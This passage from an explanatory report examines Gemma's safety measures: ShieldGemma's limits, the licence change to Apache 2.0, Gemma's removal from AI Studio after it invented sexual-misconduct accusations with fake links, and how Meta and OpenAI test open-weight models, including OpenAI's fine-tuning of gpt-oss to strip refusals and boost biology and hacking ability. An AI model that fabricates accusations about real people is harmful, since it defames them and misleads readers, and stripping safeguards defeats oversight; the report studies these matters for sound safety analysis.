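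- **Languages.** Google trained Gemma 4 on more than 140 languages. It wrote ShieldGemma's synthetic training examples in English, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* says the same of the AI-generated images for ShieldGemma 2. The classifiers may work in other languages, but the published tests do not show how well.
- **Long texts.** The larger Gemma 4 models can handle 256,000 tokens at once. Google trained the text classifiers on at most about 8,000, so a developer might have to check a long conversation in pieces and could miss a request that someone had spread across it.
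- **Sound.** Three of the five Gemma 4 models accept audio, which neither version of ShieldGemma can check directly. A developer would first have to turn speech into text.

Developers can use another company's classifier instead of the old ShieldGemma. Google could help them choose by testing current classifiers with Gemma 4 and publishing the results by language and type of harm. It could also ship the model with a filter on by default. Some people would remove the filter, but many honest developers keep the default settings, so their users would get its protection.

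## Did Gemma's licence restrain misuse, and what changed with Apache 2.0?

The licence for Gemma 1 to 3 probably did little to stop anyone determined to misuse the models. Google banned a long list of harmful uses, but it could not see what people did on their own computers, and a court might not have enforced the bans. The licence probably had more effect on companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Google dropped the bans when it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 April 2026, and gave no safety reason for doing so.

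### What did Google forbid?

Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, people accept the agreement simply by using, changing or sharing a Gemma model. They must obey the law and keep to a separate list of banned uses, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The version from February 2024 bans:

- content that violates someone's rights, such as copyright
- dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, including scams, malware, terrorist content and instructions for making illegal substances
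- content that may harm people, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and tracking people without their consent
- content meant to mislead, including impersonation and defamation
- sexually explicit content, unless it has a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose

The policy does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but its bans on crime, terrorism and illegal substances would cover almost any attempt to build one.

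Some of the bans are broad. One covers automated decisions in areas such as finance, employment and insurance, so a bank that let Gemma sort loan applications might break it even if an employee checked every result. Google's later policy for its hosted services bans such decisions only if they materially harm someone's rights and no human supervises them.

Google also banned attempts to get around Gemma's safety filters, with no exception for researchers. Removing Gemma 3's refusals in order to test how much the model could help an attacker might therefore have broken the terms, even though such tests are useful for safety.

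### How far did the restrictions reach?

Anyone who shares a model covered by the terms must include the bans as an enforceable part of their own agreement with the recipient, provide a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they changed. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model must also impose the bans on its customers.

The terms cover modified versions of Gemma and models made to imitate it, including by training on text that Gemma generated. Google claims no rights over the text itself. If a student publishes 10,000 stories generated by Gemma 3 and a start-up uses them to train a model that performs like Gemma, the terms don't cover the stories. They do cover the start-up's model, even though the start-up may never have seen them.

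Google probably could not hold the start-up to these terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that such terms can bind at most the people who deal with the AI company, not others who later use the model's output.

Google also reserved the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believed broke the agreement. This clause was already in the terms in April 2024 and remained in the edition from March 2025, the month Gemma 3 came out.

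### What would happen after a breach?

A criminal could download Gemma 3 to a private computer, train it on thousands of phishing emails and use it to write messages to a bank's customers. This would clearly break the licence terms. Removing the model's refusals beforehand can be cheap. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar of further training removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT.

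Google could not see any of this. It might find out if the criminal published the modified weights, if the police seized the computer, or if an accomplice talked. The emails would be poor evidence because they would probably carry no watermark.

If Google did identify the criminal, it could end the agreement. The criminal would then have to stop using Gemma and delete every copy, including modified ones. If he refused, Google could sue him in Santa Clara County, California, where the terms require all disputes to be heard. A lawsuit would be of little use if he lived abroad and had no property in the United States.

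Google's legal case would also be weak, because it may not own anything it can license. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, since they are numbers that make a machine work and not a creative text. Google could still claim that the criminal broke a contract, but contracts fall under state law, and some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what federal copyright law allows anyone to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect other laws, including those against computer hacking, to offer AI companies little help.

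Even if Google won, it might struggle to show that the breach had cost it money, since the bank's customers suffered the main losses. A court order to delete the model would not recover the customers' money or affect any copies the criminal had given to other people.

Google's right to restrict use remotely would not help if a criminal ran Gemma on an offline computer. Google could act remotely only if the criminal used Gemma on a service Google controlled.

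For serious misuse such as phishing, Gemma's licence mostly repeated bans that the law already imposed, and the police can enforce those laws whatever the licence allows. It also restricted some conduct that is often legal, such as making a sexual chatbot, but these uses matter less for the severe risks that Google's safety framework addresses.

### Has anyone enforced terms like these?

Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. Their article came out in 2025, so there may have been a case since. Google could still start enforcing the terms for its older models, because under the agreement it keeps its rights even if it delays using them.

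The developers of image generators had good opportunities to sue. Licences for open models such as Stable Diffusion generally ban sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people have used the models to make such images. San Francisco's City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models for this purpose, but the models' developers did not.

Meta took a different approach with Llama, using US copyright law to send takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of the first model. It gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Meta was only trying to control who could share the weights, and stopping misuse on private computers would have been harder.

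Developers enforce their rules on services they host. For example, OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to build a talking imitation of Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate.

### What did developers dislike about the terms?

Some developers did not know how to comply. Anonymoose107 wanted to build Gemma into a desktop program and asked other developers, in *How are you handling Gemma’s license for commercial apps?*, whether showing the restrictions during installation would be enough. A person working alone, without a large company's lawyers to ask, may choose a model with a simpler licence.

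Google could also change the list of banned uses at any time, so a company might spend a year building a product on Gemma and then find that a new version of the policy prohibited it. The remote restriction clause added to the uncertainty, because a business could not be sure how Google would use it or what Google would consider a reasonable belief that someone had broken the rules.

The first edition of the terms had another unpopular clause requiring users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of Gemma. The programmer Simon Willison objected on launch day that one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can change it and break prompts you have carefully tested. He then found that other developers had similar clauses. Google has since removed the clause, although it could have helped safety a little by moving honest users to versions with better safeguards.

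Henderson and Lemley also object more broadly that such terms can discourage good-faith research, limit competition and give companies something close to copyright over things that copyright does not protect. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to ban. Elected legislators have a better claim to make such rules than Google does, and a statute also applies to people who never agreed to a licence. But legislation is slow, and until it passes, developers without enforceable terms have even fewer ways to prevent harm.

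### What was the case for keeping them?

In 2024, Google defended the restrictions on safety grounds, writing that the freedom to modify open-source technology "can raise risks" when malicious actors have it, and that Gemma developers agreed to avoid harmful uses. Fortune (2024) reported that Jeanine Banks, Google's head of developer relations, gave the ban on nefarious uses as one reason for calling Gemma an "open model". Google described the licence as only one part of its approach to safety.

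The best argument for the terms is that they required companies hosting Gemma for other people to impose Google's use restrictions on their customers. Unlike Google, these companies can see the prompts their customers send and close their accounts, and the terms gave them a reason to act against misuse. This could work without a lawsuit, because most established companies would rather comply than test whether a contract with Google is enforceable.

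The terms also gave Google a reason to ask a website to take down a harmful variant of Gemma. The site might agree even if Google's legal position was uncertain, since hosting the variant could damage the site's reputation. But many sites have their own rules against malicious models, so Google may not have needed the licence to get a variant removed.

Some lawmakers also rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires the developers it covers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content and to require licensees by contract to preserve the ability to add them. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to depend on such terms until a court has tested them. A licensee who lost the licence to an open-weight model would still have the weights.

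### What does Apache 2.0 allow?

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, modify, share and sell Gemma 4 for any purpose. They do not have to pay Google or publish their changes. The main conditions are that anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

| | Gemma 1 to 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Google's list, plus anything illegal | None in the licence |
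| Duty when sharing the model | Impose the bans on recipients | Include the licence and notices |
| Models trained on Gemma's output | Covered if meant to perform like Gemma | Not mentioned |
| Remote restriction | Google reserves the right | None |
| Can Google end the permission? | Yes, after any breach | Not while the user keeps to the conditions, though a patent lawsuit over the model ends the user's patent rights |

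Criminal law still applies to people who use Gemma 4. But a user who makes a sexual chatbot where this is legal, or a researcher who removes the model's refusals to test it, no longer risks breaking Google's terms.

The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that forbid particular fields of use, so Google could not have kept the old bans and still called the licence open source in the usual sense. Google recognised this problem in 2024 and chose the term "open model" instead.

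The change is also permanent for models already released, because the Apache 2.0 copyright licence is irrevocable. Google could release Gemma 5 under stricter terms, but it could not restore the bans for people who already have Gemma 4.

Other developers have used the new freedom. *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) describes a family of programming models that the company DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and released under the MIT licence, also a standard licence without use restrictions. If DeepReinforce had built on Gemma 3, it would have had to pass Google's use restrictions on to everyone who received the models. Willison called the old terms "janky" and noted that Gemma 4 does not have them.

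Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes a similar reaction from Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who called the change "a huge milestone". Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits when they become easier to use.

### Do the old restrictions still apply anywhere?

The old terms still apply to earlier generations of Gemma, but not to Gemma 4. Google's list of covered models, last changed on 1 April 2026, includes Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n and many specialist models, such as CodeGemma and TranslateGemma.

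ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope are on the list too. A developer can therefore use Gemma 4 with no restrictions from Google, but must accept the bans before using ShieldGemma to filter its answers. It would make more sense for Google to put its safety tools under the simpler Apache 2.0 licence, so that lawyers have no reason to advise against using them.

MedGemma and TxGemma, the models for medicine and drug development, are not on the list. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), a separate policy for its collection of health models, probably covers them. The policy also bans dangerous, illegal and malicious activities. Google therefore kept a use policy in a field where some models might help with biological or chemical weapons, although it would be just as hard to enforce on a private computer.

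Restrictions also apply when people use Gemma 4 on Google's servers. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, said that people who use the model through AI Studio, Google's service for developers, must follow that service's terms and prohibited use policy, unlike people who download the weights.

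That policy is Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers the Google products that refer to it and bans content such as material that facilitates terrorism or self-harm. According to a help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations. Someone who asks Gemma 4 for malware through AI Studio therefore breaks a rule that Google has some chance of enforcing. The rule doesn't apply if they run the model on a laptop, where nobody monitors their requests.

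### Did Google give a safety reason for the change?

Google presented the new licence as a response to developers' complaints. In its launch post, Google wrote "You gave us feedback, and we listened" and said it wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers". In the post about the licence, it wrote that developers could now build without navigating "prescriptive terms of service". Google did not explain in either post why the restrictions were no longer needed for safety.

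Google could reasonably have argued that the terms did not stop determined criminals, may have discouraged useful research, and made Gemma less attractive to honest developers, who could choose Qwen 3.5 under Apache 2.0 instead. On this argument, dropping the restrictions would add very little risk if they had prevented very little harm.

But that argument would conflict with what Google wrote in 2024, when it counted the terms among its precautions. Google should have explained what would replace the terms for a much more capable model, unless they never did much, in which case it should not have presented them as a safeguard for the first Gemma models. The strongest Gemma models now have none of the licence bans that still apply to the weakest.

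To limit misuse of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind relies on technical limitations, educational material and ways for users to report abuse, according to the model card. Reports may be the only way Google hears about a dangerous variant. If someone reported a harmful but legal variant, however, Google would have no licence term to invoke against its maker. It could only ask the website hosting the variant to remove it under the site's own rules.

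## What did Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio achieve?

The removal stopped people from chatting with Gemma on one of Google's own websites, but did little else. On 31 October 2025, Google announced that it was taking Gemma out of AI Studio, its web tool for developers, after the model generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against a US senator. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, people could still download the weights, and Google later put Gemma back in AI Studio. Defamation is outside the Frontier Safety Framework, but the case shows that Google can still control access through its own services after it has published a model.

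### From the lawsuit to the removal

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025. *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) alleged that Google's AI products had spread lies about him for nearly two years, falsely describing him as a sexual abuser, a convicted criminal and a participant in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and citing news articles that did not exist.

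A week later Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised his case at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, answered that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are a known problem in language models. According to a partial transcript from Blackburn's office, he said he was not familiar with the examples, and she told him to "shut it down".

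The next day, 30 October, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second example. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had generated a story in which a state trooper accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Nobody has made such an accusation, and she ran in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn gave Google until 6 November to explain what had caused the answer, which tests and filters had failed, and how it would remove the false material from the model.

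Fox News was first to report Blackburn's letter, in Miller's *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (2025). *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Google announced the removal late on Friday 31 October, hours after Blackburn published the letter. Google said it removed Gemma because non-developers had been asking it factual questions, a use the company had never intended, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after senator accuses model*.

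Starbuck's lawyers had already warned Google in letters on 31 July and 12 August. The first Gemma statement in his lawsuit dates from 14 August, so the letters cannot have quoted the Gemma outputs he is suing over, but they may have described similar ones. Google left Gemma in AI Studio for eleven weeks after the second letter.

### Why did Gemma invent an accusation?

A language model cannot look up facts unless it is connected to a search engine or another source. It continues the text it is given with words that its training makes likely. When news articles discuss whether a politician has faced a rape accusation, somebody has usually made one, so the question itself makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Small models are especially prone to such errors because they can store fewer rare facts, such as the year of a state senate race.

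The first mistake also leads to others. Once the model has written that there was an accusation, it continues from that sentence, and stories about accusations normally include a date, an accuser and a source. Web addresses follow regular patterns, so a model can easily write a fake one that looks real.

This explanation is general, and the details of the answer about Blackburn remain unknown. Blackburn complained in November that Google had still not told her how it happened. She did not specify which Gemma model produced the answer, though Gemma 3 was the newest generation at the time.

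Starbuck's examples fit the explanation well, because Gemma seems to have made up new details each time. It named two invented accusers in answer to one question and a different invented accuser in answer to another. It said in one answer that there were no legal cases about the accusations, and in another that he was aggressively suing his accusers. If Gemma had memorised a false article about him, its answers would probably have been more consistent.

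Google may have been unable to literally remove the defamatory material from Gemma, as Blackburn requested, because the weights probably contained no such story. Google could instead train the model to admit when it does not know something, or give it a search engine and train it to check its claims. Either would reduce the number of invented accusations, including those about people who have never heard of Gemma.

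Blackburn and Starbuck both suspect political bias. Blackburn's letter gives two examples of false stories about conservatives but no comparison with other people. Starbuck offers one comparison, from 2023. He alleges that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, produced arguments for executing him but refused to produce arguments for executing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. This is more relevant evidence, but it is a single pair of requests to an older product. Outsiders could run a proper test by putting the same questions to Gemma many times about politicians of both parties and comparing how often it invented a crime.

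### Was Gemma only for developers?

Google had a reasonable point about Gemma's purpose. Developers use Gemma as a component, and a company building a news assistant with it can add a search engine, a filter and a warning about errors. Someone typing a question into AI Studio got the model without those additions.

But Google had put the model on a web page where other people could use it, and it said it removed the model because they had. Blackburn called Gemma "a publicly accessible tool" and rejected the idea that the answer was a harmless hallucination. She considered it defamation that Google had produced and distributed.

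A false statement can be both a hallucination and defamation, because "hallucination" refers to how the statement came about and "defamation" to its possible harm to someone's reputation and whether the law provides a remedy. A model's output can be defamatory even if nobody at Google intended it, although a public figure who sues in the United States must prove more than that the statement was false.

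Blackburn raised the subject again three weeks later in a letter, which her office released with *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable in all large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to mitigate the risk. She answered that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so Google already knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards.

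The comparison shows that a Google product could answer the question about Blackburn correctly. Gemini might have done better because it was a stronger model, because it could search the web, or by luck. Google may still not have solved the problem, because Starbuck alleges that Gemini also produced false accusations against him on several dates between 26 August and 9 October 2025.

### What could Google withdraw?

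Blackburn's best argument was that closing AI Studio to Gemma did nothing to contain the model, because developers had already built the same open-weight model into hundreds of applications. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. Google counts downloads rather than people, but her argument does not depend on the figure.

Google had several ways to withdraw Gemma, and chose the narrowest:

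| Step | Whom it affects | Did Google take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Gemma from the AI Studio website | People who try the model in a browser on Google's site | Yes, but it later brought Gemma back |
| Close the programming interface (API) | Apps that run Gemma on Google's servers | No |
| Take down the official downloads | People who do not yet have a copy and cannot find an unofficial one | No |
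| Release a better model | People who choose to switch | Gemma 4 followed in April 2026 |

None of these steps changes a copy that someone already has, so Google could not meet Blackburn's request to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

Keeping the API open made sense if the problem was public confusion, because a developer who writes software to call Gemma is more likely to know its limits than someone who opens a web page. But the removal didn't protect the developer's customers, who may not know those limits. If the app shows them Gemma's answers unchecked, they can read the same false story about a senator without knowing that it came from Gemma.

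Instead of removing Gemma from AI Studio, Google could have connected it to a search engine, put a prominent warning above the chat box, or blocked questions about crimes by named people. Blocking those questions would also have blocked many true answers. All three measures would have worked only on Google's own servers.

Gemma was back in AI Studio by November 2026, when Google's documentation linked to Gemma 4 there. It is unclear when it returned or what Google did to prevent the same confusion. Without a search tool, Gemma 4 can still invent an answer to a question like the one about Blackburn. Developers can give it one, which would help.

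### What has happened to Starbuck's lawsuit?

Starbuck's case is going ahead, but no court has decided whether Google defamed him. On 17 November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026, noting that Google did not claim the statements were true (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

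The decision is weak evidence about who will win. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could conceivably succeed. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring a claim to be plausible (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026).

Google cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court had rejected a defamation claim over ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after the two sides exchanged evidence, while she did not yet know what warnings Google had shown in Starbuck's case, or to whom.

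Starbuck will have a harder time proving actual malice. Because he is a public figure, he must prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. He relies partly on his lawyers' letters and partly on Gemini's output, including a statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. Gemini also generated a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of people who had received false information about him.

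Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI unreliable about him and then rely on the AI's confession. The objection is strong because a model's weights do not record its conversations with users. Unless Google had connected Gemini to its usage data, the figure was probably another hallucination. The confession about Google's motives was probably a hallucination too. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before seeing any evidence. The theory was still attracting comment in September, when Calvert (2026) discussed it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* for the American Enterprise Institute.

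The case could matter for open-weight models because Starbuck attributes 14 of the 22 statements he is suing over to Gemma. He attributes six to Gemini and does not clearly identify the product behind the other two. Gemma is a separate model that other people can run without Google, but Starbuck describes it as a tool "powered by Gemini". Adams repeats this description and refers to all the products together as "Google AI".

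The difference could affect who is responsible. Adams said one way Starbuck might prove malice is to show that the responsible people at Google knew about the statements and could have acted but did nothing. That would be much harder to prove for a copy on someone else's computer. The ruling does not address such copies, so it leaves open whether Google would be liable for what they generate.

### Does the case say anything about severe risks?

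The removal does not test the Frontier Safety Framework, because defamation is not one of the framework's risk domains. The nearest domain is harmful manipulation by highly persuasive models, whereas Gemma's answer about Blackburn was a factual error that a reader could expose by clicking on the links. Google had no critical capability level to apply, so its response is poor evidence of what it would do if a Gemma model reached one.

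The case shows that Google can act quickly on its own servers. How much that helps depends on what the user wants. Most people who ask whether a senator has committed a crime presumably want a true answer. If Gemma disappears from a website, they will use a search engine or a better chatbot, and few will download the weights. Removing Gemma from AI Studio may therefore prevent much of the harm from false answers to such questions.

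Removing Gemma from AI Studio would do little to stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person has good reason to prefer a downloaded copy even when Gemma is available there.

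## How does Google's reasoning compare with Meta's and OpenAI's?

Google, Meta and OpenAI have each published the weights of models they judged to add little danger, but they gathered different evidence first. OpenAI's researchers trained their open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it, and published the results in August 2025. Meta has promised to run a similar test before it publishes the weights of a frontier model. Google has not made that promise or published such a test of Gemma, although its framework covers more kinds of severe harm than Meta's or OpenAI's.

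### Meta's rule in 2025

In its Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), Meta worked backwards from disasters it wanted to prevent. One was the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta then described threat scenarios that might lead to such a disaster, such as a small cell learning enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. Finally, it listed the abilities a model would need to help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry.

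Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, devastating, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. It found such outcomes in two areas: cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta sorted models into three levels by how much they would help with a scenario. A moderate-risk model gave no significant uplift, and Meta could release it. A high-risk model gave significant uplift but not enough to carry out a scenario, and Meta would not release it unless mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not mitigate the risk.

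The word "uniquely" made Meta's critical level depend on other companies' models. If a rival had already published an equally helpful model, attackers would not need Meta's, so Meta's model would not be critical. Google's CCLs do not depend on rivals' models.

Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of evaluation was not yet good enough. It left the final judgement to senior staff.

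Meta was openly committed to publishing weights. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the post that announced Meta's framework, describes open-sourcing AI as "not optional" and as essential to American leadership in technology. Meta also argued that it learns about risks from outsiders who test its open models. That is a real benefit, but most outsiders can test a model only after its release, so their findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

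Llama 4 followed two months later, on 5 April 2025. NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the goal was to "build the world's leading AI, open source it, and make it universally accessible".

### What does Meta require now?

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first framework on 7 April 2026. Meta added a third area, loss of control over AI systems, and changed the consequences of each level:

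| Level | First framework (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Continue only with sufficient mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Release only with sufficient mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Release |

This retreat is smaller in practice than it looks, because Meta could already move a model down a level by mitigating the risk. The definitions changed more. Meta now mainly asks whether a model would be a material factor in a threat scenario, not whether the scenario depends on that model alone. For most cyber threats, it also compares the model's effect with a world without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore no longer gives Meta an easy way to place its own model at a lower level.

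Google mentions open weights in its framework to say when it may relax a requirement, whereas Meta mentions them mainly to add requirements. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will first train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It will also test its safeguards against people who can retrain the model, not just prompt it.

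The second requirement is very demanding. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so Meta would struggle to show that an open-weight model at the high level was safe to release. Google could try to justify such a release by pointing to an equally dangerous public model. Meta also studies comparable models, but does not say that a rival's release would make its own acceptable.

Some of Meta's examples still suit hosted models better. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, Meta might accept refusals or safe answers to 80% of the questions in the BioTIER test, and to 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. These figures would mean little for an open-weight model. Even for a hosted model, 40% is low, because more than half of the attacks could succeed.

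For cyber attacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category stays at "moderate or lower". With ten independent attempts, a model needs only a 13% chance of success on each to reach 75%.

Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as high-risk until it has tested the model on harder tasks, and will not deploy it in the meantime. The model remains high-risk if, for example, it can break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

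Meta's definition of a frontier model also covers a case that Google's can miss. Meta counts a model if it probably exceeds Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models anywhere, in one of the dangerous areas, or if Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it. Meta also counts a model that is probably as advanced as one it has already found dangerous without safeguards. A small open-weight model that matched an older, dangerous hosted model would therefore still be a frontier model. Under Google's definition, a Gemma model in that position might not get the full assessment, because newer Gemini models would be more capable.

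Meta also specifies that its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, demand more mitigations or ask for further tests, whereas Google refers to an unnamed governance function. Naming the decision-makers makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't make them independent. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also promotes Meta's models and has compared Muse Spark 1.3 favourably with its rivals.

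Meta may have since renamed or replaced version 2, which it used for its earlier releases in 2026. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that in October 2026 Meta released two hosted models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, under a framework with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer

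Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it published version 2. Muse Spark was the company's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models.

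Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the remaining risk as acceptable for deploying the model in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That judgement does not cover an open release, where users could remove the safeguards.

Meta relied heavily on those safeguards for a later version, Muse Spark 1.1. In its evaluation report, Meta wrote that without mitigations it could not rule out that the model had reached the high level for both chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. Meta then added several layers of mitigation. It may have had other reasons for keeping the first Muse Spark closed, but under its own rules it would have had trouble justifying the release of version 1.1's weights.

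Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its stated reasons were mostly about competition and usefulness. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay with the launch and criticised American restrictions that he said helped foreign laboratories. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly develop proprietary models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running the model locally for privacy and lower costs.

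Meta's brief safety argument was that it had assessed Glimmer under version 2, found that the model did not meet the definition of frontier AI, and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*.

Glimmer is very similar to Gemma 4 31B. Both have about 30 billion parameters, learned partly by imitating a larger model, and come under the Apache 2.0 licence, so neither Meta nor Google can rely on licence restrictions to limit misuse of these models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on Meta's terms for Llama, which he called "janky", a word he also used for Google's old terms.

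But Meta said publicly that Glimmer was not a frontier model and gave it a risk rating in each area. Google has done neither for Gemma 4. Meta's ratings are much less informative than test scores, because they don't show how close Glimmer came to the high level. Meta's promise to train a model in dangerous subjects before release may not have applied to Glimmer, because its framework covers frontier models. Still, Google could clear up much of the uncertainty about Gemma 4 with an equally short statement.

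Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a far more capable model than Glimmer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave version 1.2 a score of 57 on its general index and Glimmer a score of 35 (*Muse Glimmer*, 2026). On 2 September, Meta still planned to release the 1.2 weights but had not decided whether to release those of version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

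This plan is a much harder test of Meta's rule than Glimmer was. Version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable as 1.1. To publish its weights under version 2 of the framework, Meta would need better evidence that the model is below the high level, or safeguards that still work after an attacker retrains it.

### How did OpenAI test gpt-oss?

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI criticise the usual test of open-weight models, which measures only how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. They cite the first Gemma report as an example. For gpt-oss, they instead tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it.

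They compared the results with the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google's framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3, a strong hosted model, below High in both biology and cybersecurity, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another hosted product, as High in biology.

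The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. They then played the attacker's part with the larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b:

1. **They removed the refusals.** Further training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities.
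2. **They trained it in biology.** The model learned from specialist data and practised using a web browser to answer questions.
3. **They trained a separate version in hacking.** It practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and the researchers kept the professional-level ones for the final test.
4. **They compared the results.** For biology, they gave the same tests to o3 and to three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For hacking, they used only o3.

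SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more sets of biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also thank outside reviewers for their comments, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third area in its framework, because it thought gpt-oss was far below the High threshold and that a little extra training would not change this.

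### What did the training change?

The training made a large difference in biology. One test, Gryphon Free Response, requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

The model did less well at practical work. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for this. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how that people rarely write down, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

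The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology, but its lead was often small and could be due to chance. It clearly led on a new set of questions about problems in real laboratory procedures. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, another open-weight model scored close to it on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

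Training gpt-oss in hacking raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount chance could explain, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

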